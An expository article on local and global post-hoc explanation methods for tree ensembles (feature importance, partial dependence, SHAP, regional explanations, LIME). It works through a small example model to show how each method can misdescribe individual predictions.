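# Local and global post-hoc explanations of ensemble models, and how faithful the local ones are

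## Tree ensembles, and explaining the whole model or one prediction

A tree ensemble is a model that averages or adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The best-known kinds, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, are used mainly on tabular data, where each row describes a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column, or *feature*, holds a value such as age or income. Lenders and hospitals use these models for decisions they have to account for, but a single model may contain hundreds of trees and thousands of branches. Analysts therefore usually explain the model after training it, with a separate calculation that doesn't change it. Some of these calculations describe the whole model, while others explain a single prediction, such as why the model rated a particular applicant as a bad risk. People disagree about how well explanations of single predictions match what the model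 does, partly because they mean different things by "match".

### From one tree to hundreds

At its top node, the root, a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold (is income below 30,000?). The answer sends the input left or right to another comparison, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Each route from root to leaf is a rule. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (Takemura and Inoue, 2024) illustrates this with a small tree in which one rule assigns class 1 if feature x1 is at most 0.2, x2 is at most 4.5 and x4 is at most 2. If x4 is above 2 and the other two conditions hold, the tree assigns class 0. The tree divides the space of possible inputs into rectangular boxes, and its output is constant inside each box and can change only at the edges.

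If a decision tree is small enough to read, readers can explain its predictions from the tree itself. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) contrasts trees with polynomials. Every term of a polynomial affects every output, whereas a tree's prediction for one input depends only on the nodes along one path, whose length is generally exponentially smaller than the size of the tree.

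Collections of trees tend to predict better than single trees. A random forest trains each tree on its own random sample of the training data, then averages the trees' outputs for a numerical target or takes the majority vote for a class. Boosting trains the trees in sequence. The first tree makes a crude prediction, each later tree trains on the error that remains, and the model's output is the sum of all the trees. If the right answer for a row is 10 and the first tree outputs 7, the second tree's target is 3. If the second tree outputs 2, the running total is 9 and the third tree's target is 1. Real libraries shrink each tree's contribution, so the correction takes many more steps. For classification, the sum is a score on the log-odds scale, which a formula converts into a probability.

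*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the common boosting libraries grow trees of different shapes. XGBoost builds level by level, LightGBM extends one leaf at a time, which can make lopsided trees, and CatBoost uses the same comparison across an entire level. Whatever its shape, each tree's output is constant within boxes, so the ensemble's output is too, but with many more and much smaller boxes.

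A tree ensemble can have too many rules to read. According to Takemura and Inoue, K trees of height h can hold at most K × 2^h rules, so a hundred trees of height 6 can hold 6,400 and a thousand can hold 64,000. Following one input through the model leaves less to read, but still a lot. The input reaches a leaf in every tree, so the hundred trees give a hundred paths and up to 600 comparisons, many of which test the same feature against slightly different thresholds. No single path determines the output, because the model adds up the leaf values and some of them cancel out. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) argue that reporting the decision path is unhelpful for most models because they have many trees.

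### Tree ensembles beside pretrained models

When Lundberg and colleagues wrote, four of the five machine-learning models most popular with data scientists involved trees, and boosted trees routinely beat neural networks on tabular data. Boosted trees have since lost that lead in accuracy. Their main challengers are pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN, a neural network trained once on millions of synthetic tables. The user supplies the rows of a new table as context, and TabPFN makes predictions without further training.

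*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker et al., 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets and found that boosted trees were still strong contenders, though pretrained models did better on the smaller tables. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao et al., April 2026) ran a far larger comparison with default settings. On the 1,815 datasets small enough for version 2 of TabPFN, boosted trees came first on 31.6%, conventional neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. Trees did best where the features had skewed distributions. A split depends only on the order of a feature's values, so a few very large incomes do not distort it.

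By September the tie had broken. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, ranks the company's newest model first on all seven benchmarks it covers. Earlier pretrained models had fallen behind tuned conventional ones on harder data, such as very large tables or predictions for a hospital not in the training set. The new version closes most of that gap. A tuned conventional model still leads on grouped, time-ordered and large tables, but it is a neural network, not a tree ensemble.

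Benchmarks measure accuracy, though, and institutions choose models for other reasons as well. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newest pretrained models had the best average results across 14 datasets on loan default and 7 on losses after default. The same article describes boosted trees, often with a post-hoc explanation method, as the standard solution for accurate scorecards. The retail-banking project in *Beyond Churn* (2026) chose XGBoost because it handles missing data without extra work and trains quickly on ordinary processors. Tree ensembles are no longer the most accurate choice for most tables, but many lenders still use them, along with methods for explaining them.

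### One account for every input, or one for each

A *post-hoc* explanation is one produced after training, without changing the model. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) contrast this with transparency by design, where people can inspect the model itself because it is a decision tree, a short list of rules or a points system. They warn that post-hoc explanations can mislead, can be unstable and are open to manipulation. A transparent model is its own explanation, so the two cannot differ.

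A *global* explanation describes the model in the same way for every input. It may be a ranking of the features by importance, a chart of how the average output changes with a feature such as age, or a *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to imitate the ensemble. A *local* explanation applies to one input and may differ for the next. Some local methods, such as LIME, fit a simple surrogate only to the ensemble's behaviour near the input. Others, such as SHAP, are *feature attributions*, which give each feature a number for its contribution to the output.

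Takemura and Inoue suggest global explanations for someone designing a system to detect credit problems or illness early, and local ones for the people affected by its decisions. The law sometimes requires local explanations. Filom and colleagues, who work at an American lender, cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under which a financial institution must tell a declined applicant the main factors behind the decision. A list of the factors that matter across all applicants would not explain why that applicant was declined.

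There is also a technical argument for local explanations. Blanc and colleagues point out that complex models often have no good simple approximation, so a global surrogate small enough to read tends to have low fidelity. A local explanation is easier to get right because it only has to be accurate for one input and perhaps its surroundings. How much easier depends on the model, and a very small model is enough to show where the difference comes from.

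### A model small enough to check by hand

Filom and colleagues built an example with two features, X1 and X2, each ranging from −1 to 1. Zero is the only threshold, so the inputs fall into four cells. The table gives the share of inputs in each cell, the model's output there, and the change in output when one feature crosses zero while the other stays fixed.

| Cell | X1 | X2 | Share of inputs | Output | Change if X1 crosses 0 | Change if X2 crosses 0 |
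|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 0 | below 0 | 33% | 2.03 | 0 | −1.03 |
| B | above 0 | below 0 | 1% | 2.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
| C | below 0 | above 0 | 27% | 1 | +1 | +1.03 |
| D | above 0 | above 0 | 39% | 2 | −1 | +0.03 |

The mean output is 0.33 × 2.03 + 0.01 × 2.03 + 0.27 × 1 + 0.39 × 2 = 1.740.

Two different trees compute this function. The first splits on X2 at the root. If X2 is below 0, it outputs 2.03; otherwise it splits on X1 and outputs 1 or 2, so it has three leaves. The second splits on X1 at the root and then on X2 on both sides, so it has four leaves, two of which output 2.03. Both trees give the same output for every input, so their average, a random forest with two trees, also computes this function.

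The pairing is realistic, because a training algorithm could easily produce either order. Regression trees choose each split to reduce the variance of the outcome within the resulting groups. Here the variance of the outputs is 0.203 before any split. A first split on X2 reduces it to 0.160, and a first split on X1 reduces it to 0.158. That difference is small enough that the random sample each tree in a forest receives could determine which feature the tree splits on first.

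For an input in cell A, the output stays at 2.03 whatever the value of X1, as long as X2 is below 0. In cells C and D, X1 shifts the output by a full unit. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another.

No single ranking of the two features is right for every cell. In cell D, X1 matters far more than X2 (1 against 0.03). In A and B, X1 does not matter at all, and in C the two features are nearly level, with X2 slightly ahead. Ranking X2 first is therefore wrong for the 39% of inputs in D, while ranking X1 first is wrong for the 34% in A and B and slightly wrong for those in C. A better measure of importance gives better numbers but does not solve this problem, because the correct order changes from cell to cell. A local explanation can change its order accordingly.

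A global explanation in another form, such as the three-leaf tree, would work well here. The tree's output is 2.03 when X2 is below zero, and X1 determines it otherwise. A person can read the function directly when it has four cells, but nobody can do that with 6,400 rules, so people use rankings and averages, which lose the information about cell A.

### Three questions inside the word "faithful"

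People call a local explanation faithful when it describes the model correctly, but they use the word for at least three different claims and often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

*Local fidelity* is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs near the input. Researchers can measure it by sampling nearby inputs and comparing the explanation's outputs with the model's. For example, the input X1 = −0.5, X2 = −0.1 is in cell A, and the constant 2.03 is a perfect surrogate for every input with X2 below 0. Raising X2 by 0.2 drops the model's output to 1, so a neighbourhood that is slightly too wide turns a perfect score into a poor one. The analyst has to choose the width, since nothing in the model determines it.

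An explanation can closely match a model's outputs without naming the features the model used. Suppose the table has a third column, X3, that duplicates X2, as happens when a table records the same quantity in two units, and neither tree splits on X3. A surrogate that uses X3 in place of X2 still reproduces the model's output on every row, but anyone who acted on that explanation by changing X3 alone would not change the prediction.

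Attributions can also match the model's output and still be wrong about the features. Lundberg and colleagues require an attribution's numbers to add up to the output, which they call *local accuracy*. In cell A the output is 0.290 above the mean. An attribution that gives all 0.290 to X1 and nothing to X2 adds up correctly, although X1 has no effect there. Their other requirements are meant to rule out arbitrary divisions like this. Even a sensible division gives each feature a single number, which they acknowledge combines the feature's own effect with its interactions.

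An explanation can be faithful to the model and still misdescribe the process that generated the data. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and fitted a linear model to data that also contained other measurements. As they made the true relationship more curved, the linear model put more weight on the irrelevant measurements. An accurate report of those weights would give a false account of what determines the outcome. Vidal and Ferry raise a related difficulty, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect. Many models reach almost the same accuracy while relying on different features, so a correct explanation of any one of them cannot by itself show which features matter in reality.

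Filom and colleagues draw a related distinction between attributions "true to the model" and "true to the data". Attributions true to the data reflect how the features depend on each other, so they can give credit to a feature like X3 that the model never uses, because X3 carries information about X2. Whether that is an error depends on what the person asking wants to know, but such credit would still not show what causes the outcome.

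An explanation is faithful in the strict sense if it correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not the model is right about the world. For example, cell B contains only 1% of inputs, and the tree that splits on X2 first never separates them from cell A. Suppose real outcomes in cell B averaged 1 instead of 2.03. That tree's shared leaf would then output (0.33 × 2.03 + 0.01 × 1) / 0.34, or about 2.00, for both cells. The statement "X1 has no effect when X2 is below 0" would still be faithful to the tree, but in the world X1 would make a difference of about one unit.

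## Global explanations and what they hide about single predictions

Most people who explain a whole tree ensemble start with a ranking of its features, which training libraries often compute during training. In the example model, no single ranking is right for every input. Other global explanations, such as charts and simplified copies of the model, leave out different information.

### Ranking features by impurity and by shuffling

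*Impurity importance* adds up how much each feature's splits helped during training. When a regression tree splits a group of rows, the outcomes usually vary less within the two new groups than they did before. The method credits that drop to the feature in the split and weights it by the share of training rows that reached the split:

importance of feature k = sum over all splits on k of (rows at the split ÷ all rows) × (variance before the split − average variance after it)

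A feature's importance in a forest is its average importance over the trees. Classification trees use another measure of how mixed a group is instead of variance.

The two trees that compute the example model give the same output for every input but rank the features in opposite order. The total variance is 0.203. In the three-leaf tree, the first split, on X2, removes 0.043 and the later split on X1 removes the other 0.160, so X1 gets 79% of the importance. In the four-leaf tree, the first split, on X1, removes 0.045 and the later splits on X2 remove 0.158, so X2 gets 78%. Averaging the trees gives 0.102 for X1 and 0.100 for X2, so the features look almost equally important, which is not the case in either tree.

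*Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) explains other biases of impurity importance through an equivalence with linear regression. A feature's score in a tree is proportional to the share of variance that a regression on that feature's splits alone would explain. Extra inputs let a regression fit noise, so a feature with many splits scores too high, especially because the score is calculated on the tree's training rows. Features with many distinct values attract splits even when they are unrelated to the outcome. A relevant feature that is highly correlated with irrelevant ones loses splits to them and scores too low. A correction called MDI+ scores features partly on rows that each tree did not train on, and uses a regression that penalises excess splits.

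*Permutation importance* is calculated from the model's outputs, regardless of how the trees were grown. The analyst shuffles one column, which breaks its link with the rest of the row, and measures how much worse the model performs. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant that needs no true outcomes. For each row, it takes the model's output, subtracts the average output when random values replace the feature, and squares the difference. The mean of those squares is the feature's importance.

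In the example model, this gives 0.184 for X1 and 0.186 for X2. This is an improvement because both trees now get the same answer, but the two features are again nearly tied, which describes neither cell A nor cell D.

Shuffling also creates many rows of a kind that is rare in real data. Only 1% of real inputs fall in cell B, where X1 is above 0 and X2 is below 0, but after shuffling 0.40 × 0.34 = 13.6% do. Part of the score therefore depends on how the model behaves where it had almost no training data.

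### Partial dependence and the curves it averages

A *partial dependence* plot shows how the average output changes with one feature. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, give the standard estimate. The analyst sets X1 to a chosen value in every row of a background sample, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the outputs:

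PD(x1) = (1/n) × sum over rows i of model(x1, the other features of row i)

In the example, 34% of rows have X2 below 0, and the model outputs 2.03 for them whatever the value of X1. For the other 66%, it outputs 1 when X1 is below 0 and 2 when X1 is above 0.

- X1 below 0: 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.350
- X1 above 0: 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 2 = 2.010

The plot shows a step of 0.66 at zero, but the true effect is 0 for 34% of inputs and 1 for the other 66%. A lender who relied on the plot would promise an applicant in cell A an improvement of 0.66 from raising X1, when raising it would have no effect.

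*Individual conditional expectation* curves come from the same calculation without the final averaging, so the chart has one line per row. Here 34% of the lines are flat at 2.03 and 66% step from 1 to 2, which makes the interaction easy to see. Averaging can also hide a feature's effect completely. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses a model containing the term 3 × X1 × X2, where X2 is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Half the lines for X1 rise with a slope of 3 and half fall with a slope of −3, so the partial dependence plot is flat, as if the model ignored X1.

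Like shuffling, partial dependence uses unlikely rows. Cell B has a weight of 34% in the value 2.010. The few training rows in that cell could hardly have prevented the model from outputting 5 there, which would have changed the value to 0.34 × 5 + 0.66 × 2 = 3.02. Liu and colleagues accept the use of unlikely rows when the aim is to understand the model, since its behaviour outside the data is part of what it computes. They warn that it can distort the result when the aim is to learn how the features relate to the real outcome.

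An older shortcut for trees saves time but introduces an error. It goes down the tree and, at each split on another feature, weights the two branches by how many rows went each way, instead of altering every background row. For the three-leaf tree this gives the correct step of 0.66. In the four-leaf tree the split on X1 comes first, so the shortcut weights the X2 branches only by the rows already on that side, and the step shrinks to 0.43. Liu and colleagues compared the shortcut with their exact method on boosted trees for 96 datasets. On 33 of them, the shortcut's importance for at least one leading component was off by more than 30%. Exact calculation from only 100 background rows had errors that large on 9 datasets, so a modest sample was usually safer than the shortcut.

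### A simpler model in place of the ensemble

A *global surrogate* is a small model, often a shallow decision tree, trained on the ensemble's outputs instead of the real outcomes. Its fidelity is the share of rows on which it predicts the same class as the ensemble or, for numerical outputs, the share of the variance in the ensemble's outputs that it reproduces. For the example model, a surrogate with one split reproduces 22% of the variance if it splits on X1 and 21% if it splits on X2. Adding a second level of splits raises this to 100%.

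A surrogate can score high overall and still give some people a wrong explanation every time. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose output is above 1.5, so the model approves cells A, B and D and declines cell C. A surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the model on 73% of inputs, and no surrogate with a single split does better. All its errors fall on the declined applicants in cell C, to whom the lender owes a reason.

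Rule sets are another kind of simplified copy. Takemura and Inoue break an ensemble into its root-to-leaf rules and compute properties of each rule, such as its length, coverage and accuracy. The user states constraints and preferences, such as a maximum number of rules, in a logic-programming language, and a solver picks a set that satisfies them. For a local explanation, the solver considers only rules relevant to the prediction being explained. Each rule it picks comes from a tree in the ensemble, but the other trees may outvote that tree, and the accuracy scores compare rules with the true labels, not with the ensemble's predictions. Takemura and Inoue therefore present their rule sets as heuristic approximations of the model, not as formally correct explanations of it.

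A global explanation can be exact. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020), by Vidal and Schiffer, gives an algorithm that converts a random forest into a single decision tree of the smallest possible size that makes the same decision for every input. It converts the example forest, which has two trees and seven leaves, into the three-leaf tree. Someone in cell A can read a complete and correct explanation from one path: X2 is below 0, so the output is 2.03.

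A single tree that reproduces a forest exactly can be very large. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) summarises Vidal and Schiffer's proof that finding the smallest such tree is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every case. They also proved that its depth is at most the sum of the depths of the forest's trees, a limit some forests reach. A hundred trees of depth 6 could therefore require a single tree 600 levels deep. Many of the regions in such a tree don't help classify real samples, and Vidal and Schiffer found on six datasets that pruning made the trees much simpler without making their predictions worse. However, a pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest. It may predict outcomes equally well but disagree with the forest on particular inputs, and a person with such an input would get an explanation of a decision the forest did not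 make.

### Averaging local explanations

Analysts can also build a global account from local ones. The most common way uses SHAP values, which measure a feature's average effect on one output across every possible order of revealing the features. The analyst computes them for many rows and averages their absolute size. Lundberg and colleagues warn that this average mixes how large an effect is with how many people it affects, so they also plot a dot for every person. In their model of death risk, trained on 14,407 people and 79 measurements, many medical tests have low average importance but matter a great deal for a few people. An abnormal reading on any of these tests can raise predicted risk sharply, but no reading lowers it by as much.

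The same plots show interactions that partial dependence averages away. For example, the SHAP value of a systolic blood pressure of 180 differs from person to person because high blood pressure raises the model's predicted risk more in younger people.

Lundberg and colleagues also used local explanations to monitor a model over time. They trained it on one year of hospital records to predict how long a procedure would take, then ran it on the next three years as if the hospital had deployed it. They explained the model's error on each procedure rather than its prediction, so each feature received a share of the error. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the plot of the error attributed to room 6 changed visibly at that point. The plots also revealed two problems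 that the researchers had not introduced. Error from the general anaesthesia feature spiked because of a temporary fault in the hospital's record system. The feature for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, slowly went from reducing the error to increasing it as new technology and staffing changed how long its treatment took. The room swap is the strongest evidence of the three because the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

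Many scientists discard features whose average SHAP value is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can fail even when the average is exactly zero. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and the SHAP value of Feature 1 is zero at every point on the ring even though the function changes with Feature 1 there. This happens because the usual version of SHAP fills in unknown features by combining one point's Feature 1 with another point's Feature 2, and many of these combinations fall off the ring, where no data exist. The researchers chose the function's values at those off-ring points so that the contributions to Feature 1's SHAP value cancelled at every point on the ring.

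They propose averaging SHAP values over every combination of feature values, including values that never occur together. They prove that a function ignores a feature over all these combinations if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero at every one. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data independently before computing SHAP values. KernelSHAP, the most popular way to estimate SHAP values for any model, has a similar guarantee with an extra term for sampling error.

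For averages that are small but not zero, the guarantee is weak. Suppose outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are d features, and the average absolute SHAP value over the shuffled combinations is at most ε. Then some function that does not use the feature has a mean squared difference from the model of less than d² × ε. But a constant output of 0.5, which uses no features, has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25 from any such model. The bound is therefore uninformative unless ε is below 0.25 ÷ d², which for 30 features is about 0.0003. The real loss from dropping a feature may be far smaller than the bound, but the theorem does not show that it is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wanted to make a common practice sound, and they say that better methods exist for choosing features.

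### Explaining one region at a time

Regional explanations split the inputs into a few groups and explain each group separately. Laberge and colleagues arrived at them by asking why explanation methods disagree. Any model's output can be written as the sum of a constant, a main effect for each feature, and interaction terms that depend on several features together. Partial dependence reports only a feature's main effect. SHAP adds an equal share of each interaction to every feature involved, and permutation importance adds the whole interaction to each, so the three methods agree if the model has no interactions.

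The table gives X1's contribution in each cell of the example model, relative to the average output, under the three methods. For the last column, the analyst split the inputs at X2 = 0 and compared each input only with others on the same side.

| Cell | Share of inputs | Partial dependence | SHAP | Permutation | All three methods, after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | −0.39 | −0.195 | 0 | 0 |
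| B | 1% | +0.27 | +0.135 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 27% | −0.39 | −0.395 | −0.40 | −0.59 |
| D | 39% | +0.27 | +0.435 | +0.60 | +0.41 |

Before the split, two of the three methods give X1 a negative contribution in cell A, where it has no effect. After the split, all three give it zero. The effect of X2 now appears as the difference between the average outputs on the two sides of the split, 2.03 and 1.59. Both features get zero for anyone in cell A, so the explanation makes sense only together with the rule that defines the region.

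For a real ensemble, Laberge and colleagues grow a decision tree whose leaves are the regions. At each step they try splits on the features that interact most and keep the split that leaves the least interaction within the two sides. They tested this on 60 random forests and boosted models, trained on six datasets, with trees one to three levels deep. Even a random division into smaller regions reduces disagreement somewhat, because outputs vary less within a small region and the explanations shrink. So they compared their trees with random trees and with ordinary regression trees fitted to the model's output. The regression trees produced the smallest explanations, but the trees that targeted interactions reduced disagreement more, so the improvement did not come only from smaller explanations.

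In a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, whether a day was a working day ranked second by permutation importance and fourth by SHAP, but had zero importance by partial dependence. The tree split on that feature first. The effect of the hour peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Averaging over both kinds of day hides this difference, which explains the zero importance.

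Readers now have to follow one ranking per region instead of a single overall ranking, which Laberge and colleagues call a necessary drawback. Laberge and colleagues also assume that more agreement between explanation methods is better. This is reasonable in regions where no interactions remain, but where some do, the methods can agree closely and still give a wrong explanation for a particular input.

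Herbinger and colleagues extend the idea by adding a second cause of disagreement, correlation between features, and looking for regions where either or both causes are weak. Laberge and Ahmad, in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, extend it by putting interacting features into groups and explaining each group as a unit. They prove that when no interactions remain between groups, one explanation is best by every measure of faithfulness they consider. Grouping X1 and X2 would meet this condition in the example model, but the explanation would no longer show which of the two mattered.

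Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, form their groups from the importances themselves. They train one model on all the features and another without each feature in turn, and record how much each omission worsens the prediction for every row. Then they cluster rows with similar increases in error and use the cluster's average as the explanation for each member. Because the method retrains without the feature, it measures how much the feature adds to what a model can learn from the data more than how much a particular ensemble uses it. If a table contains an exact copy of X2, the model retrained without X2 can use the copy, so X2 would score zero even if the deployed ensemble relied on it for every prediction.

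A fixed set of regions is only one stopping point between local and global. Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, build a whole tree of explanations, with one for each training row at the bottom and one for the entire dataset at the top. Each row starts with its own small linear surrogate. The method chooses all the surrogates together by minimising the sum of three terms:

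- the squared error of each surrogate on inputs near its row
- a penalty on large coefficients, which keeps the explanations short
- β times the differences between the surrogates of rows that the user links as similar

When β is zero, each row is fitted independently and has its own explanation. As β rises, differences between explanations are penalized more heavily, so similar explanations merge into groups until only one remains. Merging makes the surrogates less accurate near individual rows. The first term accounts for this loss at every level of merging, whereas clustering finished local explanations would ignore it.

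Ramamurthy and colleagues applied the method to pump failures at 2,500 oil and gas wells. Midway up the tree, it produced two groups with different explanations, although both contained the same type of pump. Experts recognised that the two groups' pumps came from different manufacturers. The single explanation at the top of the tree did not show that difference, and someone reading the wells' explanations one at a time would have had to notice it across thousands of them.

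## Local surrogates and how closely they fit tree ensembles

Ramamurthy and colleagues grouped explanations of pump failures that began as separate linear formulas, one for each well. Such formulas are local surrogates. The best-known method for building them is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works the same way on a random forest as on a neural network. But a linear formula changes at a constant rate, so it cannot reproduce the steps in a forest's output.

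### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME explains one row of a table in four steps:

- It makes several thousand altered copies of the row by changing feature values at random.
- It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
- It gives each copy a weight that falls with distance from the original row.
- It fits a linear formula to the outputs, counting errors on heavily weighted copies more, and limits how many features the formula may use.

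The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, write the aim as choosing the linear formula g, with at most k features, that minimises this sum:

sum over copies z of weight(z) × (model(z) − g(z))²

weight(z) = exp(−(distance from z to the input)² ÷ width²)

A copy one width away from the input has a weight of 0.37, and a copy two widths away has a weight of 0.02. The default width is 0.75 × √d for a table with d features, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, point out that this width exceeds 1 for any table with two or more features, and argue that such a neighbourhood is not truly local.

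The point around which the copies are scattered also matters. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, describe copies scattered around the input. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe copies scattered around the average row of the table. LIME's software offers both options and uses the average row by default, so only the weights make the explanation local.

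The weights do little to focus the surrogate on the area near the input when there are many features. If the features are independent and normally distributed, combining the scatter of the samples with the weights gives another normal distribution. With d features, its centre lies a fraction 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5625 × d) of the way from the average row to the input, which is 64% for 2 features, 21% for 13 and 10% for 32. With 32 features, the explanation of an unusual applicant would mostly describe how the model treats people close to the average.

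That calculation assumes that LIME uses the raw numbers, but by default it first bins each feature at its quartiles. It then fits the formula to yes-or-no answers, such as whether a copy's income falls in the same quarter of the data as the applicant's. The coefficient for income estimates how outputs inside that quarter differ from outputs outside it. Some researchers, including Gaudel and colleagues in their test on a random forest, turn binning off so that each coefficient is a slope.

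### Fitting a line to a step

Garreau and von Luxburg (cited by Gaudel and colleagues) showed that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are the model's own slopes, rescaled. A tree ensemble has no useful slopes because its output is constant within each box-shaped region of the input space and jumps at the boundaries.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and an analyst wants to explain its output at x = 1. The analyst draws copies from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation s, then fits a line by ordinary least squares. Adding LIME's weights would have the same effect as choosing a smaller s, so the example leaves them out. For normally distributed copies, the fitted slope equals the model's average slope over the copies. This model rises only at its jump, so the average is the density of copies at zero:

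slope = φ(1/s) ÷ s, where φ is the standard normal density

The table gives the slope and two measures of fit. R² is the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the line reproduces, and the typical error is the root mean squared difference between the line and the model. The last column gives the value of x where the line crosses 0.5, which a reader of the explanation would take as the threshold. The true threshold is 0.

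| Spread s | Slope | R² | Typical error | Line's output at x = 1 | Line crosses 0.5 at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 1.00 | −933 |
| 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.98 | −3.4 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.84 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 0.176 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.69 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 0.097 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.02 |

The slope rises and then falls as the neighbourhood widens, and nothing in the model singles out one of these values as correct. Narrowing the neighbourhood lowers R², which never exceeds 0.64 even in a very wide one, but it also reduces the typical error. The measures disagree because R² compares the line with the best constant, whereas the typical error has no baseline. At a spread of 0.25, almost every copy has an output of 1, so a constant is nearly perfect and the line adds nothing. A researcher who reported only the error could call that explanation excellent,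 although it gives x almost no weight and would place the threshold at −933.

With the widest neighbourhood, by contrast, the line places the threshold almost exactly, but its output at x = 1 is 0.60, while the model's is 1.

Real ensembles have many thresholds, so the slope is the sum of all the jumps, each multiplied by the density of copies at its threshold. Suppose a forest's output rises by 0.01 at every hundredth of a unit. With a spread of 0.1, the line has a slope of 1.00 and an R² above 0.99, because the small steps approximate a straight line. With a spread of 0.001 centred midway between two jumps, the slope is nearly zero. A linear surrogate can therefore describe a forest well if the neighbourhood covers many small steps, but not if one or two large jumps account for most of the change.

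### LIME on the example model

With binning, LIME can fit a step well if a bin edge falls on the threshold. In cell A of the example model, both features are below 0, X1 has no effect, and X2 shifts the output by 1.03. Suppose LIME explains an input in this cell using 5,000 copies, with bins that split each feature at 0. It draws each feature separately, so 60% of the copies have X1 below 0 and 34% have X2 below 0, as in the data. LIME's regression also includes a small penalty on large coefficients, set to 1 here.

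| Width | Coefficient for "X1 below 0" | Coefficient for "X2 below 0" | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.03 | +0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1.06 (default) | −0.44 | +0.81 | 0.83 |
| Very wide | −0.66 | +0.63 | 0.78 |
| Correct effect in cell A | 0 | +1.03 | |

At the default width, X1's coefficient is more than half the size of X2's, although X1 has no effect on this person's output. The surrogate has no interaction term, so it averages the effect of X1 over copies on both sides of X2's threshold. With a very wide neighbourhood, the coefficient reaches −0.66, the same size as the step in the partial dependence plot, and LIME becomes a global method. At a width of 0.3, a copy that differs in one feature has a weight of about 0.000015. The copies that differ from the input then have too little total weight to overcome the penalty, so both coefficients shrink towards zero.

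A width of 0.5 gives nearly the right answer and the highest R², so an analyst who tried several widths could have found it. This works because the bins match the model's only thresholds. If X2's threshold fell in the middle of a bin, the input's own bin would contain some copies with an output of 2.03 and others with an output of 1, and no width would separate them. A forest with thousands of splits has thresholds inside almost every bin.

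### Measured fit on random forests

Gaudel and colleagues found the same collapse on a real forest, trained to classify wines, with binning turned off. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero because nearly all the weight fell on the input itself. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two wines whose fit they plotted, the surrogate explained at most 60% of the variance in the forest's outputs.

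Gaudel and colleagues' remedy, S-LIME, draws copies at the intended distance instead of drawing them widely and then giving most of them little weight. For a smooth model, its coefficients approach the model's true slopes as the neighbourhood shrinks. A forest's true slopes are zero, so the coefficients also become zero, and they call them useless at that scale. They suggest using a wider neighbourhood or replacing the linear formula with rules.

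They compared the methods at whichever width gave the highest average R². The results show how much of LIME's difficulty comes from the type of model:

| Model explained | Diabetes: LIME | Diabetes: S-LIME | Compas: LIME | Compas: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Single decision tree | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Small neural network | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

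Better sampling made the surrogate fit the neural network much more closely but improved the fit to the forest only slightly. A surrogate with a low R² can still identify the right features. For the single tree on the diabetes data, LIME found 94% of the features the tree used, and 80% of the features it selected were correct. On Compas, a dataset about reoffending, those figures were 65% and 33%.

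Laugel and colleagues wanted a surrogate that captures the border between classes near the input, but found that LIME often captured the border across the whole dataset. They trained a random forest on two interlocking crescents of points. LIME's borders had similar slopes for inputs in different places, although the forest's border ran in different directions near each one. An explanation centred partly on the average row would produce this pattern.

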